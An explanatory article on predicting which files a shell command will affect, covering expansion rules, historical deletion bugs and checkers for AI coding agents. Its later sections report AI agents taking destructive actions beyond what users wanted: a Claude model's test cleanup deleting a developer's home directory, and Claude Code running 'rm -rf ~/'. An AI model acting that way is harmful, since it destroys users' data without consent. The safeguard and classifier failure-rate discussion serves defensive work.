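# Predicting which files, processes and machines a shell command will affect before an agent runs it

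## What does a shell do to a command before it runs?

A shell is a program that reads commands as lines of text and starts other programs to carry them out. Bash is the most common shell on Linux, and the programs it starts include `rm`, which deletes files, and `mv`, which moves or renames them. In AI agents that write software, a language model composes a command, and a harness, the software around the model, passes the text to a shell. Some of these commands cannot be undone. Predicting a command's effects means identifying its targets before it runs. The targets are the files, directories, processes and machines that the command will change, stop or delete.

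The shell rewrites a command before running it, so the typed text alone does not determine what the command will affect. If someone types `rm *.log` in a directory with at least one matching file, the shell looks up the files whose names end in `.log` and passes those names to `rm` as an argument list, the separate strings that a program gets when it starts (programmers call it argv). The list does not record where each string came from. In a directory that holds only `a.log` and `b.log`, `rm *.log` and `rm a.log b.log` give `rm` the same list. Predicting what a command will affect therefore starts with predicting its argument list.

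### The order of expansion

Bash and most other Unix shells follow the POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) more or less closely. Before running a command, the shell replaces variables, wildcards, tildes and embedded commands with their values, a process called expansion. It first splits the line into words at the spaces, then takes the words through four steps in a fixed order.

1. **Tildes, variables, command substitution and arithmetic**, from left to right. A `~` at the start of a word becomes the user's home directory, and `$OUT` becomes the value of the variable `OUT`. For `$(date)` the shell runs the command `date` and inserts its output. `$((2+3))` becomes 5.
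2. **Word splitting**, which POSIX calls field splitting. Where a value from step 1 contains spaces, tabs or newlines, the shell cuts it there into several arguments. A variable named `IFS` holds the list of cutting characters, so a script can change them.
3. **Wildcards.** The shell replaces a pattern such as `*.log` by the names of the files that match it, in sorted order. If no file matches, the pattern stays as it is.
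4. **Quote removal.** The quotation marks that the user typed disappear.

Bash performs brace expansion before any of these steps, according to *Shell Expansions* in GNU's bash manual. For example, `{a,b}.txt` becomes the two words `a.txt` and `b.txt`. POSIX permits such a step but does not require it, so the same text can produce two arguments in one shell and the single file name `{a,b}.txt` in another.

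The order of these steps determines which characters in a variable's value still have a special meaning. The shell expands wildcards after variables, so a value of `*.log` will match files. Spaces in a value also keep their special meaning, but tildes, braces and dollar signs do not. A dollar sign in the output of a command substitution isn't expanded either. A variable also can't supply the username after a tilde. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) set a variable `usr` to `root` and ran `echo ~$usr`, and the shell printed `~root` instead of the root user's home directory.

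Brace expansion, word splitting and wildcard expansion can each turn one word into several, as can a few special variables that hold lists. At these points a command can gain targets its author did not intend. Greenberg and Blatt remark that expansion very easily produces too many arguments or too few.

Expansion can have effects of its own, so a checking tool can't always safely preview a command by letting the shell expand it and then stopping before it runs. *Word Expansion Supports POSIX Shell Interactivity* (Greenberg, 2018) gives the line `echo ${x=5} $((x+=1)) ${x}`. If `x` is unset beforehand, the line prints `5 6 6`, because the first expression assigns 5 to `x` and the second adds 1, both before `echo` starts. Command substitution runs a whole command during step 1, so if that command deletes a file, the preview deletes it too.

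### What quotes switch off

Single quotes prevent every expansion of the text between them, so `'$OUT/*.log'` is a literal file name with a dollar sign and an asterisk in it. Inside double quotes, the dollar sign, the backquote (an older notation for command substitution) and the backslash keep their special meaning. The shell still replaces variables, runs command substitutions and does arithmetic, but it doesn't split the results into separate words, and it treats asterisks, tildes and braces literally. A backslash outside quotes protects the one character that follows it.

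Greenberg shows how quoting changes which files a command deletes, using a directory that contains `file1`, `file2` and `file1 file2`. The variable `x` holds the third name. `rm ${x}` deletes `file1` and `file2`, because the shell splits the value at the space, while `rm "${x}"` deletes `file1 file2`. Quoting the value when assigning it to `x` does not prevent the split; the quotes have to go where the variable is used.

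Quotes also matter when a variable has no value. According to GNU's bash documentation, bash drops an unquoted `$NAME` from the argument list but passes `"$NAME"` as an empty string.

### One command, step by step

Suppose that an agent is working in the directory `/home/ana/project` and issues this command:

```
rm -rf $OUT/*.log ~/tmp "$NAME"
```

The variable `OUT` holds `build`, `NAME` holds `old notes.txt`, and `HOME`, the variable behind the tilde, holds `/home/ana`. The machine contains these files:

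```
/home/ana/project/build/app.bin
/home/ana/project/build/app.log
/home/ana/project/build/test.log
/home/ana/project/notes.txt
/home/ana/project/old notes.txt
/home/ana/tmp/draft.txt
/home/ana/tmp/photos/        (400 pictures)
```

The command has no braces, so bash's extra step changes nothing. Replacing the tilde and the variables gives:

```
rm -rf build/*.log /home/ana/tmp "old notes.txt"
```

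Word splitting comes next and finds nothing to cut. `build` contains no space, and double quotes protect the space in `old notes.txt`. (The shell would not have split the home directory even if its name had contained a space, since POSIX exempts the result of a tilde.) The wildcard step then replaces `build/*.log` by two names and passes over `app.bin`. Finally the shell removes the quotation marks and starts `rm` with this list:

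| Position | String | Origin in the typed text | What `rm` does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `rm` | `rm` | The program's own name |
| 1 | `-rf` | `-rf` | Reads two flags, `-r` and `-f` |
| 2 | `build/app.log` | `$OUT/*.log` | Deletes the file |
| 3 | `build/test.log` | `$OUT/*.log` | Deletes the file |
| 4 | `/home/ana/tmp` | `~/tmp` | Deletes the directory, the draft and the 400 pictures |
| 5 | `old notes.txt` | `"$NAME"` | Deletes the file |

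Only the quotation marks keep `rm` from deleting `notes.txt`. Without them, the shell would have split the last argument into two, `old` and `notes.txt`. No file named `old` exists, but `-f` suppresses the error for missing files, so `rm` would have deleted the wrong file without printing a message.

A command's arguments don't always include everything the command will affect. In `sort names.txt > report.txt`, the shell handles the part after the `>`, and `sort` receives only `names.txt`. Under POSIX, the shell opens and empties `report.txt` before `sort` starts, unless the user has set an option that prevents overwriting. A tool that looked only at the arguments of `sort` would miss `report.txt`, the only file the command changes.

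### Three kinds of knowledge

Filling in the table above required knowing the command's text, the machine's current state, and what `rm` does with its arguments.

The command's text shows a recursive deletion whose arguments include a wildcard, a path under the home directory and a variable, but not which files it would delete or how many.

A predictor needs the shell's live state to work out what a command will expand to: the values of the variables, the current directory and the files present. If `OUT` had been empty, the first path would have become `/*.log`, which matches names in the root directory. An expansion mistake in a script from Steam, the games service, wiped users' drives. The state also determines what `rm` runs, since a user can define an alias or a shell function with that name; otherwise, the shell searches a list of directories for the program. A file can also appear,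 or a variable change, between the check and the moment the command runs.

Predicting a command's effects requires knowing how the program interprets the strings the shell passes to it. GNU's *rm*, the manual page for the version of `rm` on most Linux systems, documents `-r` as removing directories and their contents, and `-f` as ignoring missing files and never prompting the user. The shell does not distinguish between flags, which change what a program does, and operands, which name what it acts on. If a file is named `-f`, `rm` parses that name as a flag unless the user writes `./-f` or puts `--` before it.

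*The POSIX shell is an interactive DSL for concurrency* (Greenberg, 2018) describes a typing mistake in a directory containing two files, `a` and `b`. The user means to type `mv * ../other_dir` to move both files elsewhere, but presses enter after the asterisk. The shell expands `mv *` to `mv a b`, and `mv` treats its last argument as the destination, so `a` replaces `b`, whose contents are permanently lost. With the same arguments, `ls` would only have listed the files. If the directory had also contained a third item, `c`, `mv` would have stopped with an error unless `c` was a directory.

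### Why this matters for agents

A person types one command at a time and usually looks at the directory first, while an agent can issue commands for hours, with several agents running side by side. The traditional safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a post about its coding agent Claude Code, calls this kind of review a bottleneck when sessions are long or run in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve.

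Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure alone is weak evidence because, as Anthropic concedes, most prompts probably concern routine commands that deserve approval. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports a more telling test on its blog, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline one would expect from fatigue. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated alternative, so their exact size deserves some caution.

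Mistakes are also harder to undo in a shell than on a desktop. A graphical file manager usually moves a deleted file to a trash folder, where the user can retrieve it, but `rm` bypasses the trash. GNU's full manual warns that the contents of a removed file can usually be recovered, while the shorter page shipped with the program warns only that recovering some of them "might be possible", given enough expertise or time. Both warnings are meant for people who want their data gone, so someone who has lost a project directory is safer assuming that recovery is only a possibility.

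### Two ways to be wrong

A check that runs before a command can flag a harmless command (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Claude Code has a classifier, a model that judges each action. According to *the human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic measured the classifier's false positive rate at 0.4% on real traffic and its false negative rate at 17% on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted.

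The two percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different totals. In an invented workload of 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, the check would interrupt about 4 of the 990 harmless commands. It would let through one in six of the harmful ones, or about 2 of the 10.

False negatives do the visible damage, but false positives also cause harm. Each one adds a prompt, and a user who has dismissed forty pointless warnings is likely to dismiss the next one. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other unless the check has more information. A rule that stops every `rm -rf` with a variable in its path would stop the command above when `OUT` is empty, but also when `OUT` holds `build` and the user wants to delete exactly those log files. The check has to look up the variable's value to tell the two cases apart.

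## What happens when a variable in a path is empty or wrong?

When a variable in a path is empty, the rest of the path remains and may refer to a much larger location. In `"$OUT/"*`, an empty `OUT` leaves `/*`, which matches the items in the root directory, which contains every other directory on a Unix machine. A well-known accident of this kind happened in January 2015 in the Linux version of Valve's Steam.

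A shell script named `steam.sh` starts Steam on Linux. Two of its commands caused the accident, and Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, count 342 lines between them:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
...
# Scary!
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The comment "Scary!" is Valve's own, as GamingOnLinux reported at the time.

### How the script worked out its own folder

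The first command stores the location of Steam's folder in `STEAMROOT`, and the last one empties that folder before a reinstallation. To find the folder, the script starts from `$0`, the name by which someone called it. The result depends on whether that name includes a directory:

| Step | Called as `/home/ana/steam/steam.sh` | Called as `steam.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it | `/home/ana/steam` | `steam.sh` (no slash, so nothing to remove) |
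| `cd` tries to enter that location | Succeeds | Fails, because `steam.sh` is a file |
| `&& echo $PWD` prints the current directory if `cd` succeeded | `/home/ana/steam` | Doesn't run |
| Value of `STEAMROOT` | `/home/ana/steam` | Empty |
| Pattern that the shell expands for `rm` | `/home/ana/steam/*` | `/*` |

The failed `cd` printed an error message, but command substitution captures only standard output, so `STEAMROOT` was left empty. The script kept running because shell scripts continue after a failed command by default.

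When the script's name has no directory in front of it, `${0%/*}` leaves the name unchanged, and the variable ends up empty because `cd` can't enter a file. Some accounts get this step wrong. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*, for example, says that `${0%/*}` itself becomes empty.

A user can produce the bare name by running `bash steam.sh` from Steam's folder. Running `./steam.sh` there is safe, because `${0%/*}` then gives `.`, the current directory, and `cd` succeeds.

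### What users lost

On 14 January 2015 a user called keyvin reported on GitHub, where Valve tracks Steam's bugs, that Steam had deleted everything his account owned, starting from the root directory. The loss included a 3-terabyte external drive that held his backups, though he had copies of most of his important files in the cloud. Linux shows an external drive as a folder in the same tree as all other files, in his case under `/media`, so recursively deleting `/media` also deletes the files on the drive.

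GameZone reported that two more users, d00fy and Onodera-punpun, lost their home directories. Ordinary user accounts can't delete the operating system's files, so the operating systems mostly stayed intact. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) warned that the script could erase anything the user had permission to write, including files on some kinds of network drive. Valve told GamesBeat that only "a handful of users" had reported the problem.

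### What triggered the deletion

The script deleted the user's files only if `STEAMROOT` was empty and the script reached the `rm` command. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* explains that this command is in a function named `reset_steam()`, which runs when Steam tries to repair a failed start by reinstalling itself. A user can also request the reset with an option when starting the script.

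Most reports from 2015 blamed a moved folder. Keyvin had moved his Steam folder to another drive and left a symbolic link, a small file that redirects programs to the new location, in its old place. Steam then failed to start, crashed and reinstalled itself. The move is a plausible reason for the reset, but it doesn't explain why `STEAMROOT` was empty. The shell inserts a variable's text whether or not a folder of that name exists. If `STEAMROOT` had held the path of a missing folder, the wildcard would have matched nothing and `rm` would have deleted nothing. This contradicts bit-tech's report that `STEAMROOT` expands to nothing when Steam's folder is missing, and CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files*, which gave much the same explanation.

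Calling the script by its bare name explains the empty variable. This may also be what happened to d00fy, who started `steam.sh` directly with debugging on, but neither Hackaday nor GameZone gives the exact command he typed, and a full path would have worked correctly. In keyvin's case, the name Steam used to restart its own script after the crash is unknown. Valve had not been able to reproduce the bug when it spoke to GamesBeat, so the two explanations are consistent with each other but don't fully account for the original report.

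### Why `rm` did not protect the root directory

GNU's `rm` refuses by default to delete `/` recursively. The option behind this refusal is called `--preserve-root`, and it works by comparing each argument with the root directory. The Steam command passed the comparison because the shell had already replaced `/*` by a list of ordinary directories. Small differences in how the programmer writes the path change the outcome when `STEAMROOT` is empty:

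| Command in the script | What `rm` receives | What GNU `rm` does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"` | An empty string | Deletes nothing |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"` | `/` | Refuses |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/media` and so on | Deletes everything the user has permission to delete |

One reader of GamingOnLinux suggested turning on `--preserve-root` as a workaround, but another replied that the option doesn't stop `rm` from deleting `/bin` or `/boot`. The `--one-file-system` option would have limited the damage, because it makes `rm` skip any directory on a different file system from the argument it started with. Keyvin's external drive was a separate file system inside `/media`, so `rm` would have skipped it, but the command would still have deleted his home directory.

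### Four defences, tried on this script

Shell programmers commonly recommend four protections against empty variables. Their effects on the Steam script, when a user calls it by its bare name, follow from the shell's rules:

| Defence | Change to the script | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `set -u` | One line at the top | The deletion goes ahead |
| `set -e` | One line at the top | The script stops at the assignment |
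| `${STEAMROOT:?}` | Replaces `$STEAMROOT` in the `rm` command | The script stops before `rm` starts |
| Explicit test | An `if` around the `rm` command | The script skips the deletion |

**`set -u`** makes the shell exit when a script uses a variable that has no value. It would not have caught the empty `STEAMROOT`, because the script had assigned it an empty string, which counts as a value. It would have caught a misspelling such as `$STEAMROTO`. It might also have saved some users by chance. Hackaday attributes the call to `reset_steam()` to a different variable that was unset, and `set -u` would have ended the run there if the script expanded that variable without a default value.

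`set -e` makes the shell exit when a command fails, with some exceptions. One exception covers every command in an `&&` chain except the last, so the failed `cd` doesn't trigger the exit by itself. But the chain still fails, and its exit status becomes that of the command substitution. Under POSIX, an assignment that stands alone takes the exit status of its last command substitution, so the assignment to `STEAMROOT` also fails and the shell exits 342 lines before the deletion.

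`set -e` would not have stopped the script if the programmer had written `export STEAMROOT="$(...)"`. The exit status would have come from `export`, which succeeds even when the substitution inside it fails, and the script would have continued with an empty variable. `set -e` also stops a script at harmless failures, such as when the search program `grep` finds no match. Someone who adds the option to an existing 450-line script has to check how each command in it can fail.

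`${STEAMROOT:?}` makes the shell print an error and abandon the command if the variable is unset or empty, and in a script the shell also exits. Without the colon, `${STEAMROOT?}` checks only for an unset variable and would have missed the empty value. Unlike `set -e`, this form works however the script computed the value, because the shell checks the variable when it expands the dangerous command. ShellCheck, a widely used program that looks for suspicious patterns in shell scripts, recommends `${STEAMROOT:?}` for this line.

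**An explicit test** was Valve's solution. A reader of GamingOnLinux posted the corrected code from Steam's test version on 17 January, and by 20 January Linux Today's *Linux Is Safe Again, Valve Fixes Steam Bug* (2015) was reporting the fix in Steam itself:

```
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
    rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

The test rules out an empty value and nothing else. If `STEAMROOT` somehow held `/`, the deletion would go ahead. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, give a stricter version:

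```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then
```

The program `realpath` follows links and resolves parts of a path such as `..`, so this test catches an empty value, a plain `/` and a path like `/home/..`. The paper also shows that dropping one character, so that `!=` becomes `=`, reverses the test, and the script then deletes files only when the path is the root directory.

On a machine without `realpath`, the command substitution in the correct version produces an empty string, which differs from `/`, so the test succeeds and the deletion runs. Lazarek and colleagues' description of this version as safe in every environment is therefore slightly too strong.

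### When the variable holds the wrong path

All four defences check for a missing value or a failed command. They don't help when every command succeeds and the variable holds a valid path to the wrong place.

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost about 700 GB of data this way. His thread on X, *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), explains that his AI agents kept filling the disk with temporary files in `/tmp`. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to build a sandbox that would give each agent its own disposable part of that directory. The hard part was to avoid deleting files that an agent was still using.

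Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what followed in more detail. Fable proposed code to detect running agents, and Guillemot told it the code was too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched to other models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus tested whether the safeguard would treat `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous to delete, and it did. The test's cleanup step then deleted the home directory because it used the same variable name as the test.

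An invented script shows how this can happen. Here `is_safe` stands for the safeguard, and `mktemp -d` creates an empty scratch folder:

```
dir=$(mktemp -d)                # scratch folder for the test
for dir in /tmp "$HOME"; do     # paths the safeguard should reject
    if is_safe "$dir"; then echo "safeguard missed $dir"; fi
done
rm -rf "$dir"                   # meant to delete the scratch folder
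```

The loop reuses `dir`, so after the loop the variable still holds its last value, the home directory. The safeguard can correctly reject both paths and still not prevent the loss, because the last line runs `rm` without going through the safeguard.

In this script, `dir` has a non-empty value, so `set -u` and `${dir:?}` don't raise an error. No command fails, so `set -e` doesn't stop the script either. The home directory isn't `/`, so the comparison with the root directory passes, and so does `rm`'s own check. A test that `dir` is an existing directory would also pass.

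A test that describes the intended target works better. For the Steam script, a Hackaday reader proposed resolving the path first, then requiring that it exist, have at least three parts and contain the word "steam". The cleanup step above could require that the resolved path be inside `/tmp` and have the scratch folder's prefix in its name, which would rule out the home directory.

In his first post, Guillemot instead blamed the sandbox. He wrote that Claude had tested it by running `rm -rf` on his home directory, and that "The sandbox didn't work." Tom's Hardware is a second-hand source, but its account explains how a test of the safeguard could succeed and still end in a deletion. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed. That is a guess based on Fable's better coding results, since nobody has reported running the same task on both models. Guillemot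 stopped the process too late, but later recovered most of his data from Git (which stores past versions of code), session logs and other records.

### What a checker can do about a variable

A checker can look up a variable that already has a value, but it has to read the value from the shell that will run the command. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, ordinary variables from earlier commands no longer exist, so `"$OUT/"*` expands to `/*` even if the agent set `OUT` in the previous command.

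Often there is no value to look up yet, because it will come from a command substitution, a script's arguments or an earlier line of the same script. Such a variable could in principle hold anything, including `/home`. Lazarek and colleagues, who built a script analyser named SaSh, point out that allowing for every such case would mean a warning on most practical uses of `rm`. The empty string is a more useful value to try, because failed commands, misspelled names and missing arguments all tend to produce it:

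| Command with an unknown `OUT` | Target if `OUT` is empty |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$OUT"` | None |
| `rm -rf "build/$OUT"` | All of `build` |
| `rm -rf "/tmp/$OUT"` | All of `/tmp` |
| `rm -rf "$HOME/$OUT"` | The home directory |
| `rm -rf "$OUT/"*` | Everything in the root directory |

A checker could allow the first command, ask for approval of the last two, and decide on the others by checking what the directories contain. The rule needs only the command's text, and it would have flagged the Steam deletion.

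A checker that ignores the `if` around the `rm` command would also flag Valve's corrected script. ShellCheck's 2025 version gives this false positive, while SaSh takes the condition into account and reports only the bug in the original script.

The rule misses Guillemot's kind of accident. In the invented script, an empty `dir` would make `rm -rf "$dir"` harmless, so the rule allows the command. Looking up `dir` before the script starts doesn't help, because the script hasn't assigned it yet. The checker would have to follow each assignment through the loop, or inspect the arguments when `rm` starts, since the home directory then appears among them as an ordinary path.

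## How can one path turn into several, or into the home directory?

A variable can hold exactly the right path and still cause a deletion somewhere else, if the path contains a space. Suppose that an agent runs these two lines in bash:

```
X="my path/"
rm -r $X
```

The variable on the second line has no quotes around it, so bash splits its value at the space and passes `rm` two targets, `my` and `path/`. If the current directory contains items with those names, `rm` deletes them and leaves `my path` alone. If it doesn't, `rm` prints two error messages. With quotes, `rm -r "$X"` has the single target `my path/`.

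### Where the shell cuts

A script that changes `IFS`, the shell's list of cutting characters, also changes the targets:

| `IFS` | Value of `X` | Targets of `rm -r $X` |
|---|---|---|
| Default | `my path/` | `my` and `path/` |
| Newline only | `my path/` | `my path/` |
| `/` | `build/tmp` | `build` and `tmp` |

The case in the last row can occur when a script sets `IFS` to a slash to split a path and doesn't restore it. The command then deletes all of `build` instead of one folder inside it.

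In *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames*, Spinellis (2001) argued that removing the space from `IFS` would break more than it fixed, because many scripts rely on the shell splitting text at spaces. After `A='ls -l'`, for example, `$A` works only because the shell separates `ls` from its flag. Spinellis instead recommended putting double quotes around each variable that should stay one word. He recommended changing `IFS` only for file names that come from a command substitution, where quotes would join all the names into one.

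Spinellis also showed that experts make this mistake. A loop in a classic Unix textbook by Kernighan and Pike compares each chapter file with an older copy, using `diff -b old/$i $i`. If a file is named `ch2.figure 3.dot`, `diff` receives four paths instead of two. The shell doesn't split names that a wildcard produces, so the loop puts the correct name into `i`, but the shell splits that name when the script uses `$i`. `diff` then stops with an error because it compares only two files. `rm` accepts any number of paths, so an extra one doesn't trigger an error.

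### The same line in zsh

Zsh, the default shell on Macs since 2019, doesn't split unquoted variables unless the user turns on the `SH_WORD_SPLIT` option. The two lines at the start of this section therefore target `my path/` in zsh, but `my` and `path/` in bash. Zsh does split the output of an unquoted command substitution, so `rm -r $(cat list.txt)` carries the same risk in both shells.

A checker has to know which shell will run the command, and that isn't always the user's own. A script whose first line names bash runs in bash even when someone starts it from zsh. If an agent tests a line in zsh and then saves it in such a script, the line can affect paths that it didn't affect in the test.

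### Apple's iTunes installer

Apple released iTunes 2.0 for Mac OS X late on Friday, 2 November 2001. According to The Mac Observer's *Installer Glitch In iTunes 2 For Mac OS X*, Apple withdrew the installer on Saturday morning and published a corrected version that afternoon. The installer had erased files on some Macs with more than one disk or partition. Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, replied to a message that quoted the part of the script responsible. An `if` line tests whether an old copy of iTunes exists at `$2Applications/iTunes.app`. If it does, the next line deletes it:

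```
rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null
```

Here `$2` is the script's second argument, which contained the location of the disk. The command needs `-r` because `iTunes.app` is a directory, although the Mac desktop shows it as a single file. The `2> /dev/null` at the end discards error messages.

Mac OS X shows additional disks as folders inside `/Volumes`. The name of the disk determines what an unquoted `$2` does to the `rm` command:

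| Disk name | Value of `$2` | What `rm` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Disk` | `/Volumes/Disk/` | `/Volumes/Disk/Applications/iTunes.app` | Deletes the old iTunes |
| `Disk 1` | `/Volumes/Disk 1/` | `/Volumes/Disk` and `1/Applications/iTunes.app` | Erases a different disk, if one is named `Disk` |
| `Disk` with a space before it | `/Volumes/ Disk/` | `/Volumes/` and `Disk/Applications/iTunes.app` | Erases every disk in `/Volumes` |

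The table matches reports from the time. 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2* quotes the journalist Adam Engst, who singled out disk names that begin with a space. Mac users added the space on purpose to move a name to the top of an alphabetical list.

In a Slashdot post, *iTunes 2.0 Installer Deletes Hard Drives*, Cheviot (2001) claimed to have lost more than 100 GB and guessed that hundreds or thousands of users had lost data. Apple gave no count, referring to "a limited number of systems". MacTech's *Apple recommends third party software to fix iTunes 2 Mac OS X* (2001) reported that Apple told affected users not to write anything to an erased partition and to try one of two commercial recovery programs.

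Apple's correction put double quotes around the path in both the `if` line and the `rm` line. With `"$2Applications/iTunes.app"`, `rm` receives one target, the old copy of iTunes, for each of the three disks in the table.

The correction supports the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why the deletion ran. The original `if` line also left the path unquoted, so the test should have received two pieces as well. A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that the test would then fail with an error. In bash it does, and the script skips the deletion. POSIX doesn't specify the result of such a malformed test, so another shell could have run the deletion. Commenters also disagreed about what triggered it, and one thought the user needed a partition named "Applications".

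### How a space exposes the home directory

When the shell splits a path, the first piece is everything before the first space. If that space is near the end of the path, the first piece usually names something that doesn't exist. A space directly after a slash is worse, because the first piece is then the whole parent directory.

The blog post *so it goes* (2004) describes how this happened to a Mac programmer. He had named a folder ` Test Project`, with a leading space, so that it would come first in his crowded home folder. Apple's programming tool Xcode ran a shell script that was supposed to clear out a folder inside the project:

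```
/Users/rainer/ Test Project/subfolder/
```

The shell split this path into `/Users/rainer/`, `Test` and `Project/subfolder/`, and the first of these is his home directory. He had used spaces in folder names for a year without trouble, mainly to sort his current projects first. That doesn't prove that every script quotes its paths, because one unquoted path in a rarely used command can cause such a loss.

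### Bumblebee's stray space

Bumblebee was a program for Linux laptops with two graphics chips. In May 2011 its installation script for Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, contained this line, which Virtual Curiosities reproduces from the original bug report:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

The developer meant to delete one directory deep inside `/usr`, but typed a space after `/usr`, which gave the command two targets. The first was `/usr` itself, which holds most of a Linux system's programs, and the second was a path that probably didn't exist.

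In the mailing-list thread *nvidia/nvidia systems* (2011), Martin Juhl replied to a user whose installation had stopped halfway and left a test partition without `/usr`. He apologised for the bug and said he had fixed it. In a later thread, *The /usr bug* (2011), he wrote that it had affected no more than a handful of people. The script was his own and he didn't say how he had counted, but the bug was only a few weeks old by then.

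The line that caused the iTunes accident contains no variable, so the usual advice to quote every variable wouldn't have prevented it. The shell doesn't expand anything here. It separates the two paths when it first reads the line, before it consults `IFS`, in both bash and zsh. Quoting the whole mistyped path would have made it harmless, because it would then have named a missing file. But programmers rarely quote a fixed path that they believe has no spaces, and the correct path had none.

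### When a tilde means the home directory

The shell replaces `~` by the home directory only if the tilde is unquoted and stands at the start of a word, or in a few other positions such as directly after the `=` of an assignment. For a user whose home directory is `/home/ana`:

| Typed after `rm -rf` | Target |
|---|---|
| `~` or `~/` | `/home/ana` |
| `~/"old notes"` | `old notes` in the home directory |
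| `"~"`, `\~` or `./~` | An item named `~` in the current directory |
| `"~/cache"` | `cache`, inside a directory named `~` |
| `notes.txt~` | The file `notes.txt~` |
| `notes.txt ~` | `notes.txt` and the home directory |

The last two rows differ by one space. People do type commands like the first of the two, because some text editors add a tilde to the names of backup copies.

A quoted tilde can cause an accident later. `mkdir -p "~/cache"` creates a directory named `~` in the current directory, with `cache` inside it, instead of creating `cache` in the home directory. A Python program that passes `~/cache` directly to the operating system has the same effect, because the operating system treats the tilde as an ordinary character. If the user later types the new directory's name into a shell without quotes, it refers to the home directory.

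### Two reports about Claude Code

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an accident of this kind, which a user reported on GitHub on 28 November 2025 as Claude Code issue 12637. Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory named `~`. When it later tried to remove the directory with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory. `rm -r ./~` would have removed the directory named `~` instead.

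Docker doesn't explain how the directory came about or how much the user lost. It also sells sandboxes that limit the damage from such accidents, so it has a commercial interest in these stories. @IT (2026), a Japanese trade publication, repeats Docker's account and doesn't confirm the case independently. The mechanism is not in doubt, because any POSIX shell treats an unquoted `~` this way.

The second case comes from a Reddit user called LovesWorkin, who posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* on 8 December 2025. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository (a project's folder of code), and the agent ran this command:

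```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three targets are project directories and the fourth is the home directory. `~` would have done the same damage without the "trailing slash" that Docker blames.

The evidence for several parts of this story is thin. The user learned of the command by giving a log to Claude, which picked out the line and explained it, so the diagnosis is a language model's reading of that log. The list of lost items also comes from Claude's answer, which described what such a command "would wipe out". Docker states that the files were beyond recovery, but the user was still asking in the post whether the deletion was reversible. The request Docker prints, which mentions test files, patches and plans, is a reconstruction. Docker also discusses at length a flag that turns off Claude Code's permission prompts, but doesn't establish that this user had set it.

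Nobody has shown why the agent added `~/`. Docker suggests that it may have thought the home directory was part of the cleanup, or copied a pattern from its training data. Or the repository may have contained a directory named `~`, as in the November case. `ls -F` marks directories with a slash, so it would have listed that directory as `~/`, next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`. An agent that copied the four names into an `rm` command would have produced exactly this line. This guess would explain why `~/` appears in a list of project folders.

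### What a checker can see in the text

The tilde and Bumblebee errors are visible before the command runs, without the value of any variable except `HOME`. In the iTunes command, the text shows only that a split could happen:

| Command | Visible in the text | Requires more information |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | The home directory is a target | Whether a directory named `~` exists here |
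| `rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` | `/usr` is a target | Whether the second path exists |
| `rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app` | The path may split | The value of `$2`, the value of `IFS` and the shell |
| `rm -rf "$2Applications/iTunes.app"` | The path can't split | The value of `$2` |

For the first two commands, a checker can compare each target with a list of critical paths, locations whose deletion would be a disaster. This should produce few false positives, since hardly anyone wants to delete `/usr` or a whole home directory. The extra information in the right-hand column helps explain the mistake. If a directory named `~` exists, the checker can suggest `./~`. If a target is missing, the checker can join it to the previous target and check whether the resulting path exists. On a machine with the Nvidia driver installed, joining Bumblebee's two targets gives the directory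 that the developer meant.

Unquoted variables are harder to judge from the text. Lazarek and colleagues' analyser, SaSh, looks for errors that include "dangerous word split", as in `rm -rf /usr/$1`, where `/usr/` becomes a target if `$1` starts with a space. But most values contain no spaces, and some scripts split a variable on purpose, so a rule that stopped every command with an unquoted variable would interrupt many harmless ones. Looking up the value removes most of these false positives, but in the iTunes script `$2` had no value until the installer started the script on a user's Mac.

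## Can wildcards be resolved before the command runs?

A wildcard is usually easier to resolve in advance than a variable, because the files it matches are mostly on the disk already and a checker can list them. To get the right list, the checker has to follow the same rules as the shell that will run the command, and those rules vary between shells, versions and settings.

The simplest method is to let the shell print the matches. For `rm *.log`, a checker can first run this line in the same directory:

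```
printf '%s\0' *.log
```

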